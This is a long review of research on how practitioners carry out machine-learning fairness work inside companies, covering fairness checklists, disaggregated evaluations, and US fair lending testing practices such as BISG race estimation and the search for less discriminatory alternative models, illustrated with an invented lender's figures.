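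Teams have to answer a compulsory form, but their answers may be poor. A team could write that it had considered bias and found no concerns, and a privacy specialist might not know what to ask next. Deng and colleagues document attention and allies as benefits, but don't report whether any answer delayed a launch or changed a product. In the 2026 review, Deng and colleagues urge researchers to test remedies inside real organisations, which would help to fill that gap.

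The data scientist wasn't sure that the arrangement could last and wanted senior leaders to put more resources into fairness. Both the data scientist and the product manager hoped to have a separate fairness assessment once enough people supported one. The data scientist also thought that the company should examine where privacy and fairness reinforce each other and where they conflict. They are likely to conflict over data, because privacy reviewers usually want teams to collect less personal information, but a disaggregated evaluation requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

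The tactic also depends on having a strong process to attach fairness to. All the participants who used privacy procedures worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and smaller firms may have no such procedure. Deng and colleagues note that even at large companies, staff can treat privacy as a set of requirements to get through, and they could treat fairness questions on the same form the same way. Answering a few questions is still better than ignoring a checklist, but senior managers may see the word "fairness" on a compulsory form and decide that the company has dealt with it.

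### Scores that engineers respond to

Participants also made use of engineers' liking for numbers. The product manager who ran the co-evaluation meetings struggled to get teams to accept anything unfamiliar, and so began scoring work from 1 to 10. A model feature with no analysis of fairness or explainability got a low score. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the product manager said. Another product manager used a fairness toolkit to calculate disparities between groups, which made it easier to explain to data scientists why the work mattered. A UX practitioner in the same workshop also relied on numbers with data scientists.

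The 1-to-10 scale, as the product manager described it, rewards teams for analysing fairness. A team that carefully documented an approval ratio of 0.75 might score higher than one with a fairer model and no analysis. This makes sense as a first step, because a team is unlikely to reduce a disparity it hasn't measured. But somebody who later sees an 8 out of 10 could easily take it as a rating of how fair the product is.

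Scoring the disparity itself creates a different problem. Suppose the lender's engineers are told to bring the ratio of approval rates up to 1, and they do it by approving more people in group B. They would get a perfect score by approving 60% of the group, which is 120 of its 200 applicants. Only 100 of the 200 would repay, so at least 20 people would get loans they can't pay back.

Participants knew that numbers could mislead. One product manager always showed engineers something quantitative as a "trick to communicate", but doubted that this was the best way to represent fairness. The participant who used the toolkit said that its numbers were often an inaccurate proxy for the harm a product might do. Deng and colleagues would like teams to combine numbers with evidence from users, for example by adding affected people's comments to the software that developers use to build models. They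 suggest this for future research and didn't test it.

### Why colleagues don't see the work

Bridging work is easy to overlook, partly because a good result looks simple. Readers of a clear glossary can't see how long its author spent reading papers and arguing about examples. Deng and colleagues connect this to "invisible work", an idea from the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss. A data scientist complained that teams thought fairness work meant taking figures from a table and running a statistical test, when the difficult part was deciding what to analyse and why.

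Much of the fairness work across roles also happened outside working hours. A machine-learning engineer at a small consultancy that sold advice on responsible AI kept getting the same questions about fairness from colleagues, and wrote an introductory course in their spare time. The company later made the course standard training for new employees. Keeping it current sometimes took several major revisions in a week, and the engineer said that leaders usually overlooked this work.

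Colleagues who did notice fairness work often expected it to end. When a UX practitioner scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the team hadn't already held one and found the answer. But companies often train a model on new data or sell it to new customers, and either can change who it works badly for, so last year's answer may be wrong. A subject-matter expert said colleagues discussed fairness at the start of each season "almost like an empty gesture".

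Annual performance reviews at most of the organisations didn't count fairness work, so staff had little reason to take it on. Those who cared about it felt responsible for everybody else. The engineer who wrote the course was frustrated by colleagues who avoided the work but, as a woman of colour, felt uncomfortable lecturing them about why it should be a priority. Staff from groups that AI systems often disadvantage may have more reason to speak up, but they may also suffer more for it.

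Most of the study's examples come from a few people. One product manager ran co-evaluation meetings, annotated the company's guidelines, added fairness to the privacy process and introduced the scores. A UX practitioner accounts for almost as many examples. Talkative participants always take up more room in interview studies, so this doesn't prove that the work is as concentrated inside companies, but it fits what participants said. If the work is that concentrated, a company could lose most of its bridging work when one employee resigns.

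Deng and colleagues recommend that companies include this work in performance targets and create formal roles for it, such as ethics specialist. They acknowledge that targets have the same problem as scores. A company that rewarded people for the number of fairness workshops they held would get more workshops, whether or not its products became fairer.

### From 2019 to 2025

Most of these complaints were already familiar by 2023. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed a separate, broader sample of 267 practitioners. Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time, and most said their organisations generally didn't reward them for it. In the survey, 21% said their team prioritised fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all".

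Few teams had targets for fairness work. The researchers asked only 26% of survey respondents, roughly 70 people, about fairness metrics and performance indicators, and about 16 of them said it was at least "very" accurate that their team had any. The researchers recruited through their contacts and online communities, and for the interviews they sought out teams whose products had received bad press over bias. Both methods probably attracted people with an unusual interest in fairness, so the typical team in 2019 may have done even less.

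Holstein and colleagues also described the handoff between the people who collect data and those who build models, which the 2023 study barely covers. An engineer working on automated essay marking needed examples of African American students with high marks, because without them the model couldn't learn to score such students fairly. The data collection team rarely supplied any. To find more, it would have needed to know which schools to sample and which essays were worth paying someone to mark. The engineer wanted the two groups to communicate better, and 52% of the survey respondents asked about this thought that tools to help them do so would be very or extremely useful.

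Interviewees wanted numbers to persuade colleagues that a fairness problem was real. They said their teams searched for security risks before anything went wrong, but usually looked into fairness only after customers complained. In such a company, staff could piggyback on a compulsory security or privacy review, which is an obvious place to add fairness questions.

UX and AI staff still had trouble coordinating. Earlier research had found that designers were left out of decisions about data. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (2022), a designer found it "very odd" that nobody had invited designers to the session where staff labelled the training data, even though those labels shape what users experience. A UX practitioner in *How Do UX Practitioners Communicate AI as a Design Material?* (2023) tried to bridge the two teams, but didn't know the data well enough and didn't find out what was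 happening until after the product shipped.

Bruun, Van Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Coordination Mechanisms in AI Development*, interviewed 15 UX designers and AI developers and analysed their answers using the management scholar Henry Mintzberg's theory of coordination. In that theory, people can coordinate by adjusting to each other as they work, or an organisation can standardise their outputs or skills in advance. Bruun and colleagues warn that standardising outputs and skills is a risky way to coordinate separately organised UX and AI teams. They also describe unequal power between such teams.

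The study covered UX work in general, but its warning also applies to fairness. The lender's average error rate is a standardised output, and data scientists can deliver a satisfactory 6% without anyone who receives it learning about group B. Co-evaluation meetings let people adjust to one another directly, but they are slower and take more of everyone's time.

By 2025, some companies had started employing people to evaluate fairness. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 experts, 11 from industry and ten from universities. The interviews were mainly about recommender systems, which choose what to show people on services such as music apps. Experts on fairness are more likely than other staff to have a job in it, so we can't use this sample to estimate how common such jobs have become. The fairness studies also aren't fully independent of one another.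 Holstein also co-wrote the 2023 study, and Michael Madaio co-wrote both that study and *Pragmatic Fairness*.

Using a specialist evaluator adds another handoff, because a different team usually owns the model. *Measuring the Immeasurable*, the longer account of the interviews in Smith (2025), describes a practitioner whose colleagues sometimes had no time in the current quarter and asked the evaluators to come back in three to six months, which the practitioner thought was reasonable. Another practitioner saw an advantage in keeping evaluation separate, because modelling teams want to launch quickly and have a conflict of interest when they evaluate their own work.

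Smith and colleagues group the obstacles into competing interests, a lack of power or access, and the need to win support from leadership. Evaluators respond by satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. One team couldn't study enough real users, so it set up test accounts, such as one for a nurse in Bangladesh, and looked at what the system recommended to each. This kind of user-focused evaluation needs few resources, but the people the accounts represent don't take part. Other evaluators chose simple metrics because executives could understand them. Two practitioners still learned about problems from complaints, including ones on social media, much as teams had in 2019.

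Three practitioners described a way to settle the conflict between fairness and business performance. They make the model as fair as possible without letting performance fall by more than a given amount.

| Model | Profit (current model = 100) | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 100 | 0.75 |
| Second | 99.5 | 0.80 |
| Third | 98 | 0.90 |

If X is 1%, the lender picks the second model, and if X is 2%, it picks the third. So whoever sets X decides how much fairness the lender will pay for, even if an evaluator does all the measuring. The lender could instead set a minimum ratio of 0.85 and choose the most profitable model that meets it, which would be the third. Smith suggests this might be closer to the ideal, but that companies often put business objectives first.

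One can object that the term "pragmatic fairness" makes doing too little sound respectable. Smith concedes that simplified metrics, invented users and waiting for complaints can all make things worse for the people affected, but defends small improvements as better than none. That defence is stronger if small improvements lead to larger ones. One expert expected simple metrics to develop into better ones, and the practitioners who added questions to privacy forms hoped for a proper fairness assessment later, but neither study followed anyone long enough to establish whether these improvements happened.

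A few of the experts suggested easy ways to improve the work in the meantime. One recommended writing out in plain English what a rise or fall in a metric would mean for a person affected by the system, then asking how the number could improve without helping that person. At the lender, this would reveal the 20 unaffordable loans behind a perfect approval ratio. Another had seen teams use "fairness" for almost any need unrelated to profit, and found that they made more progress once they named the specific problem they wanted to fix.

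Neither habit needs a budget, but staff still have to make time for it. One industry practitioner described colleagues who sincerely believed fairness was the right thing to do and were also thinking about which of their other tasks would get them promoted.

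## A fairness checklist from design to daily use

A written checklist might make fairness work a normal part of building a product and less dependent on one committed employee. Michael Madaio, who co-wrote the 2023 study of 17 companies, led one study that designed such a checklist and two that looked at the work it involves. Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research worked on all three, so the later studies aren't an independent check on the first.

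### Designing the checklist

By 2020, several companies and public bodies had published AI ethics checklists. Most were lists of yes-or-no questions, and few of their designers had involved the people who would use them. Designing checklists without their users had already caused problems in aviation. Aircraft manufacturers often wrote the checklists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped items that seemed to repeat other checks. In the 1980s, misused checklists contributed to a series of airline crashes.

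For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They held 14 interviews about how people dealt with fairness problems, while two of the researchers drafted a checklist with colleagues. In 27 workshops, 38 practitioners then suggested changes on sticky notes and used coloured dots to mark items that would be easy or difficult for their team. In the second round, the researchers also showed participants storyboards, such as one of a product manager adapting the list for a team, and asked what would go wrong. The sample included 15 product or programme managers and 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers, but nobody with a legal or policy job title.

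*AI Fairness Checklist* (Madaio et al.) divides the finished list into six stages and suggests existing meetings where teams could work through each stage.

| Stage | Suggested occasion | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Envision | Meeting to approve a product idea | Describes the system's purpose and who might benefit or suffer from it |
| Define | Design review | Chooses the data, the model's objective and the fairness criteria |
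| Prototype | Decision on whether to continue | Tests the prototype against the criteria and with a range of people |
| Build | Review before shipping | Repeats the tests on the version that customers will use |
| Launch | Final review before launch | Sets up ways to receive complaints and withdraw the system |
| Evolve | Regular product review | Keeps checking the criteria and who the system affects |

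In the first stage, teams think about whose power the system would increase and whose it would reduce. In the second stage, they write down the assumptions behind their design and consider whether they can justify them. At CarCorp, somebody would have had to write that dealers were unlikely to finance people with credit scores below 500, and that the evidence for this was market research and word of mouth. If a team finds a possible harm and can't remove it, the usual instruction is to document why and consider abandoning the project.

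Another item in the second stage is to set fairness criteria, including how far the system may deviate from them. The team at the invented lender could require approval rates for good borrowers to differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. The model, with rates of 96.7% and 81%, would fail. But the team would also complete the item if it set the limit at 20 points, and the same model would then pass.

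The researchers included no thresholds in the checklist. Some practitioners had worried that teams would find fixed targets easy to meet without making anything fairer. That worry is reasonable, but leaving thresholds out means that the people who want to launch the product may be the ones who set them. The checklist's introduction warns that completing it will not guarantee fairness and that its purpose is to prompt discussion.

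### What practitioners thought would make it fail

Many of the practitioners worked under strong pressure to ship. "I get paid to go fast," said one software engineer, whose competitors released something every week. A data scientist felt like an "annoying squeaky wheel" for raising fairness problems, because the process had no point at which anyone was supposed to raise them. A designer had heard senior employees tell a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, advice that is harder for junior staff to follow.

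A checklist could help people who raise fairness problems, because doing so at the required moment is only following the process. Practitioners had seen this happen with accessibility, the work of making products usable by disabled people. One product manager said that teams at first didn't delay launches over accessibility problems, but "now they definitely block shipping". Madaio and colleagues also cite research showing that surgical checklists made nurses more confident about raising safety concerns and surgeons more likely to listen.

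The practitioners worried most that teams would treat the list as a box to tick. One compared it to security checklists that had convinced people their software was safe when it wasn't. Another said that companies often reward product managers for appearing to have done the right thing. A product manager suggested showing a vice-president a quarterly chart that rated each manager green, yellow or red on fairness. The chart might get a neglected team some help, but it would also give every manager a reason to report green.

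Teams expected particular trouble with two parts of the checklist, consulting a wide range of people and monitoring fairness after launch. They lacked the money and methods for wide consultation, and they usually monitored launched products for things like speed and revenue but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. For consultants, a further problem was that a customer might take over the finished system. Practitioners at startups said they had no formal process for any part of software development, and so no regular reviews to attach a checklist to.

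The best measurements of box-ticking come from academic research, not products. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 answers to a compulsory checklist for papers at a 2025 conference on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. In the main track, they rated 44.9% of the explanations for "no" answers as poor or in bad faith because the text was brief or empty. They also found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work, and that 6% of the checklists contained contradictory answers.

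A product team that has to complete a form before a launch is in a fairly similar position to researchers submitting papers, although their incentives differ. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would at least get rid of the empty answers. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for researchers and engineers, has people debate the checklist in groups, which is closer to Madaio's approach.

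### Choosing whose errors to measure

Several items on the checklist require teams to test their fairness criteria. One common test is a disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group. Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how teams plan these evaluations in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*. Their 33 participants came from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team. Seven of the teams then attended two 90-minute workshops, where they chose performance metrics, the groups to compare and the data to use. Six of these seven teams worked on language products such as chatbots and text prediction.

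The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and the researchers encouraged the teams to keep planning in between. None of the teams did, although they had volunteered for a study of fairness.

Some teams had an obvious metric, such as the standard word error rate for speech recognition, which can be calculated for each group, but most did not. One team working on text prediction normally counted how often users accepted its suggestions, but its product manager didn't think this captured whether the product was achieving what they wanted. Two groups could accept suggestions equally often while one of them received far more offensive ones. The team invented a metric for output quality and the severity of failures. Several teams with new metrics then struggled to agree on whether to use them for the evaluation.

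The argument over metrics was fiercest on a team that built fraud detection for companies running money-transfer services. The people responsible for catching fraud wanted the strictest possible model, but the business side didn't want to flag almost every client. One participant said the dispute "came close to becoming a literal fight". The team got the two sides to meet and eventually "gave in to the commercial point of view".

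People whose payments the model might wrongly flag weren't part of that discussion. They may have benefited from the result, since a more lenient model makes fewer false accusations. But the two sides had argued about overall performance, and even if the overall rate of false accusations falls, the rate for one group can still be much higher than for others. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team couldn't choose a metric without consulting its stakeholders again. Its technical manager said the customer decides which metric is best.

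Many teams may not reach this argument. Of the 26 practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed, 11 used ordinary performance metrics as a substitute for measuring fairness, and only three reported explicit fairness metrics.

Teams also had to decide which groups to compare. Participants wanted advice from specialists and from people who belonged to those groups, such as speakers of underrepresented dialects. Their companies normally consulted only customers and users, and many teams did so only to get feedback on a product. Participants therefore relied on their own experiences to guess who might suffer, which works badly when most of a team comes from similar backgrounds.

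Every team thought of more groups than it could study in one evaluation, and deciding which to study first caused the most debate in the workshops. One applied scientist suggested multiplying the severity of a harm by the share of users in the group. For example, a chatbot might mildly annoy a group that makes up 60% of its users and seriously insult another that makes up 5%. If the team rates the harms 2 and 9 out of 10, the scores are 1.2 and 0.45, so it studies the larger group first. Even the highest severity rating, 10, would give the smaller group a score of only 0.5.

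Three of the seven teams considered how easily they could fix a problem. One had found that it could quickly improve its product for speakers of British English. Madaio and colleagues point out that these speakers probably didn't get especially bad results and aren't a group that AI systems typically disadvantage.

Participants also considered the risk of bad publicity. This can direct attention to serious harms. For example, one participant ranked speakers of African American language high on severity and at least medium on publicity. But considering publicity also favours groups whose complaints are likely to spread on social media.

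Business priorities affected the choice most directly by setting the order in which companies entered new markets. Participants on almost every team said they ranked markets in tiers. One company usually started with English speakers in the United States and Canada and added other languages later, mostly based on business opportunity. If fairness testing follows the same order, people in the least profitable markets wait longest for anyone to check whether the product treats them fairly. A product manager added that if the product makes people more productive, a two-year delay for some languages widens the gap in opportunity.

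A lack of data limited the choice further. Privacy rules kept teams from collecting demographic information, and some teams' customer contracts made it even harder. Several teams considered asking their own colleagues for messages and demographic details. One participant objected that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us". A fairness test on such data could easily give a good result only because the data left out people who write differently.

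Managers often wanted evidence of harm before they would pay for an evaluation, but the teams hoped to get that evidence from the evaluation itself. To solve this, participants wanted senior leaders to provide a budget, a company-wide list of groups to consider and a central store of test data. They may also have wanted someone else to be responsible for deciding which groups mattered. Madaio and colleagues doubt that a company-wide list would reflect the needs of marginalised groups if the same business priorities shaped it.

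The teams planned their evaluations but didn't carry them out during the study, so we don't know which plans would have been feasible within their budgets. The teams also planned these evaluations voluntarily, and companies that require disaggregated evaluations may plan them differently.

### Adapting the list to a product

Madaio's checklist is meant for any AI product, so each team has to adapt it. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt it to their own work while thinking aloud, in interviews of about an hour each. The participants also drew storyboards of how their teams had adapted a checklist or would adapt one. The researchers did not watch any teams at work, and only three participants had used this checklist before.

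Deng and colleagues cite the study in their 2026 review as a sign that practitioners now customise fairness checklists and build them into their daily work. That claim is too strong, because only three participants had used such a checklist before and the sample came partly from the researchers' own contacts. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan co-wrote both the study and the review.

The study is more useful for its description of the work needed to adapt a checklist. Madaio and colleagues call this articulation work, a term they connect to Anselm Strauss. It means the planning, coordination and persuasion that fit people's tasks together and keep them together when circumstances change. It includes bridging work between roles, as well as routine tasks such as assigning work and setting deadlines.

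A data science manager who consulted on healthcare projects described starting with a general checklist and adding items about protecting patients' information. The team discussed the checklist at a half-day kickoff meeting or at a separate meeting. Other participants wanted to reorganise the checklist by theme, build it into the software they used to plan and release code, or add it to a privacy review to avoid "review fatigue".

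Somebody also had to turn the checklist's questions into tasks. A participant who worked on policy and risk loved the question about who gains and loses power, but expected colleagues to respond, "What do I do about that?" At the lender, the software would take power from loan officers who now make exceptions for seasonal workers. The product manager could ask a designer to add a way for refused applicants to reach a loan officer, ask the data scientists to count how many good borrowers the software refuses, and give both a deadline.

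Participants mostly expected product, programme or project managers to take charge, because these managers already handled legal and compliance requirements. Data scientists would help them decide which items applied. Far fewer participants mentioned outside experts, although one in healthcare wanted to include doctors, nurses and the person who does the billing.

Giving the job to product managers is practical, but they often answer for the launch date too. At the lender, a manager with a bonus for launching on time would decide which fairness items were relevant. Even a careful manager can cut too much. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that documented one dataset and reused its modified template for another that seemed similar, but the template lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second.

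Teams that build on another company's language model may not be able to complete the early stages of the checklist, because the supplier has already chosen the training data, often without saying much about it. These teams then have to decide which items to skip and which are the supplier's responsibility.

Adapting the list together could also give a team a shared vocabulary. The healthcare consultant's team discussed early on whether a model should include race or gender, and agreed that it depended on the model's purpose. When the question came up again, they could refer to that discussion and explain that this model needed the information to measure disparities. Without that discussion, a new colleague might have deleted the columns, thinking this would make the model fairer.

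Another participant, who designed systems for clients, thought that the awareness people gained from working through a checklist mattered more than the finished document. If so, having a product manager adapt the list alone in an afternoon is probably the worst way to do it, even though it is the fastest. The data scientists and designers would miss a discussion that might have shown them they meant different things by "fair".

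### The checklist as a boundary object

The three studies record what practitioners thought and, in a few cases, how they had used a checklist. None measured whether a product became fairer. In 2020, Madaio and colleagues planned to try their checklist with teams, but the 2024 study was not such a trial. Any conclusion about how the checklist can affect cooperation between roles is therefore an inference from practitioners' accounts.

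The list could serve as a boundary object. It resembles the standardised forms in Star and Griesemer's museum study, and each team can keep a more precise local version. Of Carlile's three boundaries, it most clearly helps at the one where people lack a shared vocabulary. For example, the introduction distinguishes between unfairly allocating opportunities, providing a worse service to some people, and reinforcing stereotypes. An engineer and a designer who have both read it can say which of these they are worried about.

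A fairness checklist can help when people use the same words to mean different things, provided they discuss the items together. When a lender's data scientists and lawyers discuss the item "Define fairness criteria", they have to find out whether they both take fairness to mean equal approval rates. If each group fills in a section separately, they may not discover that they disagree until the results arrive.

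The checklist does little to resolve conflicting interests. It gives people an occasion to raise a conflict before launch, which helps an employee who would otherwise have to interrupt a meeting. But the lender's team could complete every item, document that it had no time to reduce the disparity, and still launch on Friday.

Participants in the 2024 study didn't know who should decide whether a team had completed a checklist item properly, or who could stop a project after a bad result. One product manager wanted an adviser with the training to review the answers and the authority to approve them. A consultant saw the conflict throughout clients' organisations, where executives worried about responsible AI while middle managers wanted the best performance figures. The healthcare consultant thought the checklist was useful for people who discuss ethics in good faith, but didn't know how to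 get a company to do that.

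## Lawyers and engineers in US fair lending programmes

US lenders had reason to test their models for unfairness long before technology companies wrote checklists. For about 50 years, federal law has barred them from discriminating, and regulators inspect them for compliance. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first detailed account of how lenders do this work. It draws on interviews with 11 engineers, ten people from third parties such as vendors, seven lawyers and seven regulators. Some had held more than one of these roles.

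The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and the 35 who agreed came from dozens of organisations. The sample lacks small lenders and state regulators, and participants had good reason not to describe anything that could get an employer sued. The study isn't fully independent of the earlier ones, because Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the CarCorp paper, and Wesley Deng, who led the study of 17 companies, also worked on it. But it includes lawyers, who are almost absent from those studies.

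All participants at regulated lenders who discussed the matter described a team responsible for fair lending. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

### Two kinds of discrimination

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers mortgages and other housing transactions. Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination under these laws. One is disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. A lender generally can't use race as a model input. It also can't use a close proxy, meaning an input that helps the model only or mainly because it is correlated with race.

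Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) sets out the traditional test, in which the burden of proof shifts between the two sides:

1. The person suing shows that the model disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need.
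3. The person suing shows that a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need.

A disparity is therefore not illegal in itself. At the invented lender, group B's approval rate is 0.75 of group A's, which might be enough for the first step. The lender would reply that its model predicts repayment well. The case would then depend on whether another model could also predict repayment well with a smaller disparity.

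In 2026 the federal government removed disparate impact from its ECOA rules, but lenders built their programmes around these steps and around a conflict between disparate impact and disparate treatment. To find and reduce a disparate impact, somebody has to know which group people belong to. But many lenders fear that using this information to build a model would be disparate treatment.

Regulators influence the programmes more than courts do. The agency that handles job discrimination mostly waits for complaints, whereas financial regulators can examine a lender that nobody has complained about. Participants said these examinations worried their employers more than lawsuits did.

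### From a new model to sign-off

After data scientists build a model, the lender rates its fair lending risk. Models that directly affect customers, such as those used to set interest rates or decide who gets a loan, receive the closest review.

Reviewers first ask whether each input is intuitively connected to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. Some lenders keep a green list of acceptable inputs, a yellow list of inputs that need more analysis and a red list of banned ones.

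The fair lending team or an outside firm then tests the riskiest models for disparate impact. For approvals, they often use the approval ratio, which lawyers call the adverse impact ratio. For interest rates, they can use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation across all borrowers. If group A pays 12% on average, group B pays 14% and the standard deviation is five percentage points, the result is 0.4.

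Lenders disagree about what counts as a problem. One lawyer's institution compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the risk low if the model doesn't make the historical disparity worse. This is a weak test, because a less discriminatory alternative can exist even when a model matches past default rates. Another lawyer's bank often skips statistical testing for models with ordinary credit data, partly because staff aren't sure what they would change.

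If the tests find a disparate impact, many lenders search for an alternative model. Most participants described "drop-one" analysis, in which somebody removes one input, retrains the model, checks the disparity, and repeats for each input. A model with 50 inputs gives only 50 alternatives this way. Several engineers thought the method no longer worked for complex models. A few lenders build thousands of candidates with different settings and choose the fairest one whose performance is within 1–2% of the best.

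The fair lending team then makes a recommendation, but it usually can't stop a launch. An engineer described the team as a "legal advisor" whose advice the business could ignore. An executive can decide that a fairer model costs too much, as long as the business accepts the legal risk. Staff write a memo for regulators describing the model, its test results, any alternatives they found and why the lender rejected them.

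This process is much more formal than what most technology companies had in the earlier studies, and it makes clear who decides. It can still produce paperwork without doing much to improve fairness. One participant who had worked as both a regulator and an engineer said that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search rather than a better model.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

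Mortgage applicants can disclose their race, but lenders mostly lack this information for other loans. Federal rules generally stop them from asking unless they use the answers to test themselves for discrimination, and many prefer not to ask even for that purpose.

Lenders often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, described the method in a 2014 white paper. Black and colleagues found that the white paper gave lenders tacit permission to use BISG.

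Suppose that 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 60% to group A. Three in every 10,000 members of group B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in every 10,000 of group A. The method multiplies the two figures for each group, giving 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group A. The estimated chance that the applicant belongs to group B is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. This assumes that, within each group, people with that surname are no more likely than others to live in that neighbourhood.

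A lender that puts this applicant in group B has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, and such errors affect the approval ratio. Suppose the invented lender misclassifies 80 of its 1,000 applicants, 40 from each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The estimated group B then contains 160 people with an approval rate of 45% and 40 with a rate of 60%, so its estimated overall rate is 48%. Group A's is 59.25%. The estimated ratio is therefore 0.81 instead of 0.75, and the lender would pass a test with a minimum of 0.80.

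Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. The method more easily identifies members of group B who live in areas with many other members. If those areas are poorer, the people identified may have lower approval rates than group B as a whole.

The estimates for some groups are too poor to use. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, left Native American and multiracial applicants out of its tests of one lender for this reason. Lenders also tend to test only for race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics, such as age. An engineer said they were "not very interested" in finding ways to test for the others, because regulators seemed satisfied.

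### What model builders may find out

Many lenders don't let data scientists see demographic data. These lenders separate the "first line" of staff, who build models, from the "second line", who check them. At some lenders, the first line can't see the results of disparity tests either. An engineer described colleagues who "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong.

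At the invented lender, the data scientists would hear only that the model had failed. They might remove an input and wait for another test, without knowing that the model wrongly refuses 19% of group B's good borrowers. They could easily make the disparity worse. A vendor said that the separation effectively requires two complete modelling teams. One engineer wanted data scientists to consider fairness while building a model, and left an employer partly over this.

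Lenders have reasons for separating model development from fairness testing. If data scientists never see anyone's race, they can't put it in the model, and the lender can more easily defend itself against a claim of disparate treatment. Independent testers are also under less pressure to approve a colleague's work. According to 2021 conference slides published by the Philadelphia Fed, the separation has some benefits, but first-line developers can't automatically weigh fairness against credit outcomes.

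As a compromise, one lender lets its data scientists run an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. It limits the number of runs because, after 150 attempts, they could work out which inputs track race from how the estimate changed. Other lenders have the first line build the best-performing model and only then test it for disparities. This separates the two steps while letting the people who know the model do both.

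Lawyers' caution also affects the methods lenders use to reduce disparities. Some engineers had permission to use demographic data to choose among models after training. One had used adversarial networks, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and its feedback helps reduce them, and found this much more effective than drop-one analysis. Many lenders avoid such methods because they consider them too close to disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with the view that lenders can't use any demographic data to develop a model, but they don't argue the legal point in detail. Participants wanted regulators to approve specific methods, although some thought the lack of guidance had given them room to experiment.

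Attorney-client privilege gives companies another reason to restrict results. It protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so the other side in a lawsuit can't demand them. Black and colleagues told interviewees they weren't seeking privileged information, and they report little about how privilege affects lenders' tests.

In a recent employment case, job applicants sued Workday, alleging that its screening software was more likely to reject people who were African American, disabled or over 40, and asked for the results of its bias tests. In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California refused their request. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were for legal advice and not business use, and Workday hadn't submitted the data to a regulator.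 Workday had also restricted the tests to people who needed them to give legal advice, according to the law firm Houston Harbaugh.

Maatman and colleagues, whose firm advises employers, recommend that companies conduct bias tests under the direction of lawyers. This might encourage testing by a company that would otherwise fear creating evidence against itself. But the company may then have trouble using the results to improve its product. If data scientists use them to choose a model's inputs, the other side could argue that the tests had a business purpose and aren't covered by legal privilege. Lenders also can't assume that their tests would be protected, because they often run them for compliance and show them to examiners.

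### Choosing between two models

Suppose the second line at the invented lender finds an alternative and tests it on the same 1,000 past applicants. A good loan earns the lender $1,000, and a bad one loses $2,000.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group A | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, group B | 45% | 49% |
| Approval ratio | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Good borrowers refused | 35 | 33 |
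| Bad borrowers approved | 25 | 31 |
| Correct decisions | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Profit | $495,000 | $485,000 |

The fair lending team can recommend the alternative, and lawyers can advise on the risk of rejecting it. Model risk staff may object to the loss of accuracy. In the programmes that Black and colleagues describe, a business-side executive would make the decision, and a regulator or court might later disagree.

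Lenders apply different standards to that decision. A former regulator knew several companies that tolerated no fall in performance, and they would reject the alternative. A lender that allows a fall of 1% would accept it, as would one that applied the tolerance it uses for ageing models. A vendor pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a similar fall was unacceptable when it reduced a disparity. The difference is hard to justify unless the lender can show that one fall costs more than the other.

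The executive might prefer to look at profit, which falls by 2% to $485,000 under the alternative. One lawyer said that lenders didn't have to make "unprofitable decisions", but the alternative is still profitable.

The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for how well a less discriminatory alternative must perform. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) quotes the official interpretation of the ECOA rules at the time, under which the test was whether less discriminatory means could "reasonably" achieve the business need "as well". Some courts in other discrimination cases have required an "equally effective" alternative, and at least one of them took this to mean comparable, not identical. Both standards leave room to argue about a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

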